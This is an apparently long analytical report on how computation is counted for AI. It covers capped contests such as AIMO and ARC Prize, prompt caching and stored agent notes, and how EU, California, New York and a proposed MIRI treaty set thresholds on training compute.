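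Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether AI companies do this, but found that the conditions for it are in place. One is that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute, so each token takes less compute to produce.

Models probably can't shrink indefinitely, though estimates of the limit differ. Ruiloba Portilla cites one study that trained models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter without harming their performance. Another estimate puts the smallest practical size at about 30% of the Chinchilla recommendation. A third study found that models below a certain size never learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

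The other condition is that good answers are getting cheaper fast. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied the price of each model's output by the number of tokens it needed to complete the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. By this measure, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost about $14 in a year.

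The rate is very uncertain. A weighted average of the same data gives a factor of 32,000 a year, but only 27 without the lowest score level, where the unusually expensive o1 distorts the trend. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9 to 900, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Prices fell because of better hardware as well as smaller models and better methods, so the computation needed for each answer has probably fallen more slowly.

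## Contests that cap computation at run time: AIMO-2 and ARC Prize 2025

Some AI contests fix the hardware and the time for answering but leave preparation almost unrestricted. A team may spend months training a model on a large cluster, but the finished program gets only a few hours on a small machine. Two such contests in 2025 were AIMO-2, on olympiad mathematics, and ARC Prize 2025, on visual puzzles. Systems without the cap have since attempted the same or similar problems, and comparing their results with the entrants' gives some idea of how much the cap lowered scores.

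### Fifty problems in five hours

The AIMO Prize runs contests for programs that solve mathematical olympiad problems. More than 2,200 teams entered AIMO-2, its second contest, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. Each program had five hours to answer 50 problems offline on four L4 GPUs, a modest type of graphics processor. The organisers had never published the problems online, so no team could store the answers in advance. NemoSkills, a team from NVIDIA, won by solving 34 problems.

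*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team began its preparation with 620,000 discussions from Art of Problem Solving, a website for mathematics students. A language model picked out the problems, dropped multiple-choice questions and other unsuitable ones, and turned proof exercises into questions with a definite answer. That left 540,000 problems. Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then wrote up to 32 solutions to each, 5.2 million in all. The team kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer. When a problem had no known answer, the team treated the models' most common answer as correct.

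NemoSkills trained its contest model on only part of this collection, 2.2 million of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. A short second round of training, on 15,000 examples, taught the model to write and run Python code in the middle of a solution. The team then took a weighted average of the model's parameters from before and after the second round. The averaged model was more accurate than either version, and its solutions were about a fifth shorter than the second-round model's, which saved time in the contest.

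With a vote among 64 answers, the distilled contest model matched DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, it scored 65% to DeepSeek-R1's 59%, though only the contest model could run code.

The contest limited only a tiny part of the computation behind these answers. NemoSkills measured its program at 554 tokens a second, or about 10 million tokens in five hours. If the 2.2 million training solutions averaged 5,000 tokens, they contained 11 billion tokens, and the model trained on them eight times. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as answering, so this stage alone took roughly 26,000 times as much computation as the contest. The estimate leaves out the original training of Qwen2.5 and the computation DeepSeek-R1 used to write the solutions. Training on this scale would make no sense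 as a way to save computation on 50 problems, but it was the main way to solve more of them under the cap.

### Getting more out of each second

AIMO-2 limited time and hardware rather than FLOP, so NemoSkills could also prepare by making its program faster. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 raised its speed from 210 tokens a second to 310. The team then trained a small extra network to guess the next three tokens, which the main model could check in a single step. All three guesses passed about 65% of the time, and the speed rose to 554 tokens a second with little change in accuracy. Storing the weights in 4 bits gave 436 tokens a second without the guessing network, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 83% to 73%.

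The program allowed 350 seconds per problem, enough to write about 15 solutions of typical length. It chose the answer by majority vote and cancelled the remaining solutions once the first four or five agreed. A later problem could use up to 210 seconds of the time saved.

NemoSkills left its GenSelect method out of its entry because of the time limit. In GenSelect, a model reads up to 16 candidate solutions, compares them and picks the most promising. The team had found that comparing solutions worked better than judging each one separately.

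### The rerun without time limits

AIMO Prize later reran the two best programs on eight H100 GPUs with no time limits. It also tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, at three levels of compute. All of them attempted the 50 problems behind the public leaderboard, which ranked teams during the contest. NemoSkills had scored its winning 34 on a separate set of 50 private problems. AIMO Prize reported the results on its website in *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking* (2025).

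| System | Under contest limits | Without contest limits |
|---|---|---|
| NemoSkills | 33 | 35 |
| Second team | 34 | 35 |
| o3-preview, low compute | | 43 |
| o3-preview, medium compute | | 46 |
| o3-preview, high compute | | 47 |

The first two rows suggest that preparation had already provided most of the benefit that longer thinking could. Eight H100s can perform well over ten times as many operations a second as four L4s, yet the programs solved only one or two more problems with the H100s. Gains that small could be due to chance. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran an unchanged program 21 times in the next AIMO contest, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems.

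But the rerun removed the time limit for a program that was designed to run for five hours and chose its answers by majority vote. In NemoSkills' own tests, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 81% of problems, but the majority vote was correct on only 69%, and faster hardware does not help the program identify the correct answer among its attempts.

Without the cap, NemoSkills could also have chosen a larger model and kept GenSelect. Its later models give a rough idea of how much that would have helped. The figures below are calculated from the scores that Moshkov and colleagues reported on a test set of 256 competition problems.

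| Model | Problems solved out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Contest model, 14 billion parameters, majority vote | 175 |
| Later model of the same size, majority vote | 188 |
| Later model with 32 billion parameters, GenSelect | 196 |

With better training, a model of the same size solved 13 more of the 256 problems, and the larger model with GenSelect solved another eight, equivalent to one or two in a contest of 50. NemoSkills also had a 14-billion-parameter model before the deadline that did better in testing. The team never got a high contest score with it, perhaps because the model's solutions were about 10% longer and the team's time management relied on finishing easy problems quickly.

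These alternatives do not come close to explaining o3-preview's lead. At its highest compute setting, o3-preview solved 12 more problems than NemoSkills did in the rerun, and at its lowest it solved eight more. Most of the lead therefore did not depend on the higher setting, although even the lowest may have used more computation than NemoSkills did. OpenAI has not published the model's size or training compute, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of longer thinking from that of a larger model or more training. Nitarach gives the score in the same evaluation as 50 out of 50, three more than the highest score in the table.

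Removing the cap from a finished program barely improved its score on these problems. Designing the program to run without a cap would probably have let it solve a few more. The full gap of 12 overestimates the cap's effect, because o3-preview also benefited from whatever training OpenAI had given it.

### AIMO-3: one H100 and a stronger model

The next contest, AIMO-3, attracted more than 4,000 teams (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Programs again had five hours for 50 problems, now up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and ran on a single H100. The main prize required 47 correct answers. Kosuke Nakago, a machine-learning engineer who took part, reports in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (2026) that nobody reached that score. Nitarach gives 46 as the highest score on the leaderboard, but the ranking changed considerably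 in the final results.

Nitarach entered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without any further training. The program attempted each problem eight times, with Python available, and chose an answer by a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. Its average score was 39.3 and its best was 42. Nitarach describes this as using no training compute, but that counts only the entrant's own compute. OpenAI had already trained the model and released it, so every team could start from it.

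The model's weights took up about 75 GB of the H100's 80 GB of memory. Nitarach also tried the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Success per attempt | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 69% | 39.3 (21 runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 54% | 28.3 (3 runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 61% | 31.0 (3 runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 52% | 26 (1 run) |

A small model can sometimes outperform a large one by making many attempts, but here all the attempts shared one processor and one time limit. Increasing the number of attempts from eight to 32 left less time for each, so each was less likely to succeed, and the score fell. The last figure comes from a single run, but it is well below what the smaller model would have needed to catch up with the larger one.

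Nitarach tried different prompts, sampling settings and mixtures of strategies with the larger model, and found no reliable improvement. One prompt scored 41, then 38 and 34 on repeat runs. Nakago's team found that training on the mathematical datasets available to researchers easily improved models of about 20 billion parameters, but that models above 100 billion were very difficult to improve this way.

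The contest's hosts measured how often gpt-oss-120b found at least one correct answer in repeated attempts. It did so on about 45.5 of the 50 problems with 20 attempts per problem, and on about 49 with 100. Nitarach attributes the shortfall in the contest score to voting, which can reject a correct answer in favour of a more common wrong one. Voting is probably only part of the explanation, because the contest program made only eight attempts per problem and must sometimes have found no correct answer.

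Nakago calls competition mathematics easy to guess but hard to verify, and points out that a larger vote can even do worse than a single guess. That would also explain the small gains in the AIMO-2 rerun. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a later system that used its extra computation differently. For the 2026 IMO, it used a large amount of run-time compute to run versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra trained to write, verify, grade and refine proofs.

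Luck also affected the scores in AIMO-3. Programs received the problems one at a time in random order, so they had to set the time for each problem before the later ones arrived. Nakago found that risky time management could win even if it lowered a program's average score, because only the highest scores earned prizes. By his estimate, if 200 teams submitted such a program, about four would reach 45. The top score among thousands of entries therefore overstates the score a well-prepared program can usually get under the cap.

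In June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest that asks for written proofs of six problems, graded by experts, instead of numerical answers. It allows only models from three fully open families. Programs cannot choose between proofs by majority vote, as they can with numbers, so they will need another way to select their answers.

### ARC Prize 2025: puzzles designed to defeat preparation

ARC Prize uses puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and it gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule because the designers didn't want programs to be able to prepare for any particular one. In tests of ARC-AGI-2, the set used in 2025, at least two members of the public with no training solved each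 puzzle.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the contest, which ran from March to November 2025. NVARC, another NVIDIA team, won with a score of 24.03% on 120 private puzzles, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. No team won the grand prize, which required 85%.

NVARC did its slow reasoning before the contest, in an offline pipeline that produced synthetic puzzles, and trained its model on those puzzles. The model could learn patterns that many puzzles share, but it could not store the answers to the private puzzles in advance. NVIDIA says that scale and memorisation cannot solve ARC-AGI tasks.

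The rest of the method ran during the contest. NVARC built on the ARChitects team's 2024 entry, which used test-time training. For each puzzle, the program adjusts the model's weights so that it better reproduces the example pairs, then applies the adjusted model to the new grid. As in the storm-drain example, the work at run time starts from what was prepared beforehand.

CompressARC does all its training at run time. For each puzzle, it starts with a randomly initialized network of only 76,000 parameters and trains it for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics processor, without using any other puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24% for NVARC. NVARC's advance preparation is the most obvious difference between the two programs, but they also differ in size and design, so preparation may not account for the whole gap.

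### What more money per puzzle bought

Commercial models scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, at a higher price. Chollet and colleagues give results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone and with a program from the company Poetiq that has the model repeatedly refine its solutions using feedback.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
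| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program | late 2025 | 54% | $31 |

The entries in the last two rows use the same model, so the 23-point difference comes from run-time work. Poetiq's program cost about 38 times as much per puzzle as the model alone, and about 155 times as much as NVARC's entry. A cap of $0.20 a puzzle would have ruled out Poetiq's program. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle.

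Extra computation may have helped more here than in the AIMO-2 rerun because a program can partially check its work on an ARC puzzle by testing a proposed rule on the example pairs and discarding it if it fails. An olympiad problem has no such examples. Villalobos and Atkinson likewise expected run-time compute to replace the most training on tasks where answers can be checked with little computation. But longer thinking is not always necessary. On one puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-1 set, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while Google's slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

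NVARC's score is only roughly comparable with those of the commercial models. A commercial price includes more than the cost of running a processor. ARC Prize also keeps its private puzzles away from commercial services, so the Gemini scores probably come from a separate semi-private set, which may have leaked.

The commercial models also had more preparation. Chollet and colleagues argue that current models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covered the subject, and warn that this can inflate scores even when the test puzzles stay secret. Štefánik and colleagues raise a similar doubt about math, reporting that altering olympiad problems, for example by changing the numbers, can systematically mislead leading models. The gap between 24% and 31% may therefore be due more to Google's training than to the extra 61 cents.

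### The 2026 ARC contests

In 2026, ARC Prize is running capped contests on two sets of puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* keeps the target score of 85%, to be reached within the computing limits of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. It offers $700,000 in prizes. This is the contest's last year, so the top score will win the grand prize even if it falls short of the target. Entries close on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December.

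The other contest uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which a program has to discover the rules by acting. It is harder to prepare for such games, and the program has to divide its limited computation among many moves. ARC Prize named three winning teams at a first milestone at the end of June. One ran Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, inside a program that could generate several candidate actions, score them and choose among them, but the team's best run used none of these features.

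## AI agents that compute and store results between tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as web search. It often has the relevant material long before anyone asks about it. For example, a coding assistant can read through a program overnight, and a legal assistant may have a contract for days before a lawyer asks about a clause. Neither training compute nor a count of the tokens in each answer includes the work done in this interval.

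An agent or its operator can store intermediate values or conclusions between tasks. Keeping intermediate values in an exact cache avoids recomputing them and doesn't change the model's answer. Stored conclusions, such as notes, plans, code or earlier answers, can greatly reduce how much reasoning the model has to do, but they may be wrong for a new task.

### Exact caches: storing a processed prompt

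A transformer computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each layer. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and takes in information from their values. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains that without a key-value cache, the model would recompute these numbers for all earlier tokens each time it produced a new one. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, it would compute keys and values about 10.5 million times instead of 11,000.

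Prompt caching extends this to separate requests:

1. The provider processes the first prompt and stores its keys and values up to a chosen point.
2. When another request arrives, the provider looks for the longest stored text that matches the beginning of the new prompt exactly.
3. It loads the stored numbers and processes only the rest of the prompt.
4. The model then writes its answer as usual.

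A new prompt has to match the cached one from the first token because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Adding text at the end leaves the stored keys and values valid, but if a date in the first line changes, those for all later tokens can't be reused. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that the response is identical to the one the model would give without caching. OpenAI points out that the model still generates a new response each time, so two identical requests can get different answers, as they can without a cache.

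For most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for at least 30 minutes, and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Ten requests with the same prompt therefore cost 2.15 times the price of processing it once, instead of ten times. Storing the prompt saves money from the second request onward. Storage for at least 12 hours costs 2.5 times the normal price and saves money from the third. A developer can also have OpenAI process a prompt before the first question arrives.

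*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching for agents that had 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions and answered research questions by searching the web. With the best caching method for each of four models, costs fell by 41% to 80%, and the first token of a response arrived 6% to 31% sooner. GPT-4o responded 31% sooner when the cache held only the instructions, but 9% later when it held the whole conversation, probably because the provider spent time storing search results that no later request would reuse.

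### Sleep-time compute: working before the question

An exact cache saves the model from reading a document again, but the model still has to reason about it for every question. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models do some of that reasoning before the question arrived. They gave the model only the context of each problem at first. The model drew inferences from it, tried to predict the question, and wrote notes, which it could revise up to ten times. It then received the question and answered from the notes with a much smaller token budget.

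In one example, the context describes a juggler with 240 balls. A quarter are tennis balls, of which a third are black, and a fifth of the black ones are marked. The rest are golf balls, of which a third are cyan, and half of the cyan ones are marked. Before any question arrives, a model can work out that there are 60 tennis balls, 4 of them marked, and 180 golf balls, 30 of them marked. The question is then how many balls are marked in total, so the model only has to add 4 and 30 to get 34.

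Lin and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems and on 60 problems from the AIME exam. With notes, the models needed about a fifth as many tokens at run time for the same accuracy, although o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on AIME, with similar computation at run time. But on the school problems, five sets of notes written in parallel generally worked better than ten.

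Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. Lin and colleagues used another language model to estimate each question's probability given its context, and the advantage of the notes grew with that probability. But accuracy was much lower when the models had to guess the question and answer it in advance.

On the school problems, models with a large run-time budget did slightly better without notes, perhaps because the notes were distracting. A test on 33 software changes showed a similar pattern. At low budgets, preparation cut run-time tokens by a factor of up to about 1.5, but at high budgets the agent did better without it. This test is weak evidence about programming ability because it scored only whether the agent edited the right files, not whether the code worked.

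Lin and colleagues also had models answer several questions about the same context. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. Preparation was less worthwhile with fewer questions. They counted each run-time token as ten times as expensive as a token written in advance, because fast responses can cost about ten times as much. The saving in computation is therefore smaller than the saving in cost. If every token counted equally, preparation would need ten times as many questions to break even.

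### Stored plans

Notes on one document are of little use for another, but a plan may work for both. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, built a system that stores plans from finished tasks. It works as follows:

1. A small model reduces the new task to a keyword, such as "mean calculation".
2. The system looks for a stored plan with the same keyword.
3. If it finds one, a small model adapts the plan to the new task. Otherwise, a large model writes a new plan.
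4. Another model carries out the plan, and the planning model revises it if necessary.
5. After a successful run with a new plan, the system removes names, numbers and other details, and stores what remains as a template.

On five sets of tasks, the system cut costs by 50% on average and kept about 97% of the accuracy of a system that always planned with the large model. The table gives the results on GAIA, a varied set of tasks for AI assistants.

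| Planning method | Total cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Large model every time | $69.02 | 37.58% |
| Stored plans, adapted by a small model | $16.27 | 36.97% |
| Small model every time | $3.16 | 19.39% |

With stored plans, the system solved only about one fewer task in 165 than the large model did. Few GAIA tasks resemble each other, so the system seldom found a stored plan that fit an entire new task. It saved money mainly by reusing earlier plans when the agent had to revise its approach.

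On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, more reuse came with lower accuracy and lower cost. When the system could store only one plan, it reused plans for 2% of the questions, answered 92% correctly and cost $3.97. When it could store 100, it reused plans for 46%, answered 85.5% correctly and cost $1.86. Storing complete records of earlier runs instead of short templates was less accurate and cost more, with 72% correct at $1.99, because the small model handled the long records poorly.

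The store starts empty, so the system saves little on the first tasks. After the first fifth of the FinanceBench questions, it had found a stored plan for only 14% of them, compared with nearly half by the end. An operator who knows what kind of tasks to expect can fill the store beforehand.

### Reusing earlier reasoning

Earlier answers can also shorten the reasoning on similar questions. Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Can Past Experience Accelerate LLM Reasoning?*, tested this with two changes to existing methods. They gave the model a memory of its earlier questions and answers and let it stop as soon as an answer scored above a threshold.

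The saving depends on both using examples from memory and stopping once an answer passes the threshold. If each attempt at a question has a 20% chance of passing, the model needs five attempts on average. If the examples raise the chance to 40%, it needs 2.5. A program that always generated 16 answers before choosing one would save no attempts, however useful the examples were.

Pan and Zhao turned ten mathematics problems into sets of 20 related questions at four levels of similarity, from identical questions to ones that shared only the underlying knowledge. They combined five kinds of memory with four reasoning methods. In 47.5% of the settings tested, the model used at least 10% less computation than it did without a memory. The largest reduction was 56%, on questions with the same structure but different numbers. In that case, the model searched through a tree of reasoning steps and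 had earlier questions and answers in its prompt.

These figures probably overstate the saving, because Pan and Zhao counted only the answers, search steps or tokens the model generated, depending on the method. They left out the computation needed to read earlier examples or train the model on them.

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) reuses reasoning within a single question. Partway through its chain of thought, the model starts a second process that drafts an answer while the reasoning continues. When the reasoning ends, the model checks the draft's tokens in parallel, as NemoSkills' contest program did with its guessed tokens. If a token had a probability of 0.8 when drafted and has 0.6 given the full reasoning, the model keeps it with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. At the first rejected token, the model starts writing the answer itself but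 keeps the draft, because later passages may still be usable. If the new text matches part of the draft, the model checks the draft's next tokens and can accept several at once.

With exact checking, using a draft does not change the quality of the output. The method cut total time by up to 24.1%, but it does not reduce total computation, because the model completes all its reasoning and also writes the draft. It would therefore help an agent meet a time limit but not a limit on FLOP.

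### Accounting for work done the night before

Suppose a rule limits agents to writing 2,000 tokens per question. A law firm's agent needs 10,000 tokens to answer a typical question about a long contract. On Monday night, a second agent spends 200,000 tokens analysing the contract and saves its notes in a file. With the notes, the first agent needs only 2,000 tokens per question, the same fivefold reduction that Lin and colleagues found. On Tuesday it answers 40 questions without exceeding the limit.

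| What an inspector counts | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Answering agent, total | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| Note-writing agent, total | 0 | 200,000 |
| Monday | 0 | 200,000 |
| Tuesday | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| Both days and both agents | 400,000 | 280,000 |

A count of computation per question leaves out the preparation. A count per agent includes it only if the inspector also checks the agent that wrote the notes, and a hundred other agents could use the same file without the work appearing in their totals. A count per day includes all of it, but on a day when nobody asked a question. A limit of 100,000 tokens a day would have stopped the Monday session, though the firm could have stayed under the limit by spreading the work over two nights.

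In this example, preparation reduces the total because 40 questions arrive, more than the 25 (200,000 / 8,000) needed to break even. If only ten arrived, the agents would write 220,000 tokens with preparation, compared with 100,000 without it. Counting only the tokens written after each question arrives would still give 2,000 per answer, although the true average would be 22,000.

An inspector could instead divide the 200,000 tokens of preparation evenly among the questions. With 40 questions, each answer would count as 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 tokens. But nobody knows on Tuesday morning how many questions will come. The first answer would have to count as 202,000 tokens, and the average would fall with each later question answered from the notes.

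These counts also leave out the tokens the agent reads. If the notes are 5,000 tokens long, the agent reads 200,000 tokens of notes over 40 questions, as many as the other agent wrote to produce the notes. An exact cache avoids most of that work, but providers differ in how they count cached tokens towards rate limits. OpenAI counts them towards a customer's limit on tokens per minute. Anthropic counts tokens when it writes them to the cache but not when it reads them back, according to its *Rate limits*. A customer limited to two million input tokens a minute can therefore process ten million if 80% come from the cache, compared with two million under OpenAI's rule.

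### Outdated notes, wrong matches and stored errors

Stored conclusions can become outdated. If someone corrected the juggler's total from 240 balls to 480, the old notes would still give 34 marked balls, but the right answer would be 68. An exact cache detects such a change if the new text is in the prompt, because the text no longer matches, but not if the agent keeps using an old copy. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that edits to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for its coding agent, do not take effect during a session.

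Exact caches also expire, after five minutes by default at Anthropic and after at most 24 hours at OpenAI, whereas a file of notes stays as it is until someone updates or deletes it. Lin and colleagues left contexts that change between questions to future work.

A system can also retrieve an entry that does not fit the new task. Two questions about a company's profit in different years may look almost identical, so a system that stores answers and matches questions by similar wording could return the wrong year's figure. A stored plan would still work, because the agent looks up the figure each time. But a stored plan can also be wrong for a task, as Zhang and colleagues found when they relaxed the matching rule on FinanceBench.

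| Match between keywords | Questions with a reused plan | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| More than 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83% |
| More than 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77% |

Out of every 100 questions, the system reused plans for 18 more in the last row than in the first, and answered 8.5 fewer correctly. Looser matching halved the cost, but nearly half of the extra reuses may have led to a wrong answer.

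Some stored entries are wrong from the start. Suppose a model misreads a payment clause 5% of the time. If it rereads the clause for each of 40 questions, it will get about two answers wrong on average. If it reads the clause once and stores its conclusion, there is a 5% chance that all 40 answers are wrong and a 95% chance that none are. The average is the same, but a majority vote over several attempts no longer helps, because every attempt relies on the same stored conclusion. Alver and Precup had a similar concern about programs that update stored estimates from a poor model of the world.

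Storing only successful results reduces this risk, but it requires a way to tell which results are successful. Zhang and colleagues' system stores a plan only after the agent has produced a correct answer, which is easy to check on a test with known answers and harder in ordinary use. Pan and Zhao proved that their method does not need more computation as its memory grows, but the proof assumes that the memories are correct and do not make the model's answers worse. In their experiments, the memory held answers the model had generated itself.

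The model could check its notes before using them, but checking uses some of the computation that the notes were meant to save. In their prompts, Lin and colleagues tell the model not to recompute anything already in the notes when the token budget is smallest, and to recompute every number it takes from them when the budget is largest. A strict limit on tokens per question therefore encourages an agent to rely on stored conclusions and leaves it fewer tokens for checking them.

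## Legal and treaty thresholds on training compute

Laws on advanced AI single out models by the computation used to train them and don't count the computation they use in service. This gap is the opposite of the one in the law firm example, where the agent could pass an inspection on Tuesday because nobody counted the work done on Monday.

Most of these thresholds impose extra duties on developers who cross them, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting accidents, but don't forbid anything. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above a certain size.

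### Why legislators chose training compute

Regulators need to know which models to watch, preferably before anyone can use them. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before they start. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. One is the familiar 6ND formula, based on the numbers of parameters and tokens. The other uses the hardware:

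C = N · L · H · U,

where N is the number of processors, L is the running time in seconds, H is each processor's peak speed and U is the share of that speed it actually reaches. For example, 10,000 processors with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of it, perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

The other reason is that, for years, models trained with more computation were predictably more capable. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that this allowed regulators to target a handful of leading systems and leave the rest of the industry alone.

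The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Under its guidelines, for instance, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to play chess is not a general-purpose model. The Commission leaves open the possibility of using a different measure later.

### The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A law passed that July postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains.

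A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Act's preamble includes computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission interprets this as covering "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", which would include reinforcement learning. If synthetic data (text or other material that a model has generated) is private, the provider must count the computation used to generate all of it, including samples it discarded.

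The Commission also lists computation that providers can leave out, including the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. The table applies the Commission's rules to a hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters.

| Work | FLOP | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 22 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A larger model writes 2 trillion tokens of private training data | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
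| Reinforcement learning on 5 trillion generated tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training the larger model | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | 10²³ | No |
| Safety tests | 10²² | No |
| A year of answers to 300 million daily users | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No |

The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, it could exclude the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate that data, and the total would fall to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Either way, the total excludes the largest item, the compute used to train the larger model.

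A developer could use the distillation rule repeatedly. Suppose each new model takes 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and generating its private training data with the previous model takes another 2 × 10²⁴. Each model then counts as 9 × 10²⁴. After five such models, the developer has used 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but none of the models has reached the threshold. This works only if each model starts with a new pre-training run, because any further training by the same provider counts towards the existing model's total. The Commission could still designate one of the models on other grounds.

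According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore add almost 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, nearly as much as the threshold, to a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties. NemoSkills, which trained an existing Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, used far less than a third of the original compute.

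Estimates near the threshold are also uncertain, since the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

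According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law applies to developers who have "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so it can apply before the model is finished. But most of its requirements apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

| Computation | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
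|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Synthetic data made by another model | Included if the data is private | No explicit rule |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Excluded | No explicit rule |
| Answers to users after release | Excluded | Excluded |

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30% of the main threshold and close to the EU's one-third rule.

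New York's RAISE Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 extended to a model distilled from a covered one if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The June version therefore shows how a distillation rule could work, but it may not reflect what the final law requires.

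### MIRI's three treaty limits

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla summarises its limits as follows.

| Type of training | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | The developer must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
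| Post-training | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The treaty's ban on training runs starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. That limit falls between the training compute of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger. Under the treaty, a developer could train a model like the smaller one with approval, but not one like the larger.

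A separate limit on post-training closes a gap in the overall limit. Models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, and a developer could keep improving one of them without starting another large run. Post-training can also add a lot of capability with relatively little computation, as GPT-5 suggests.

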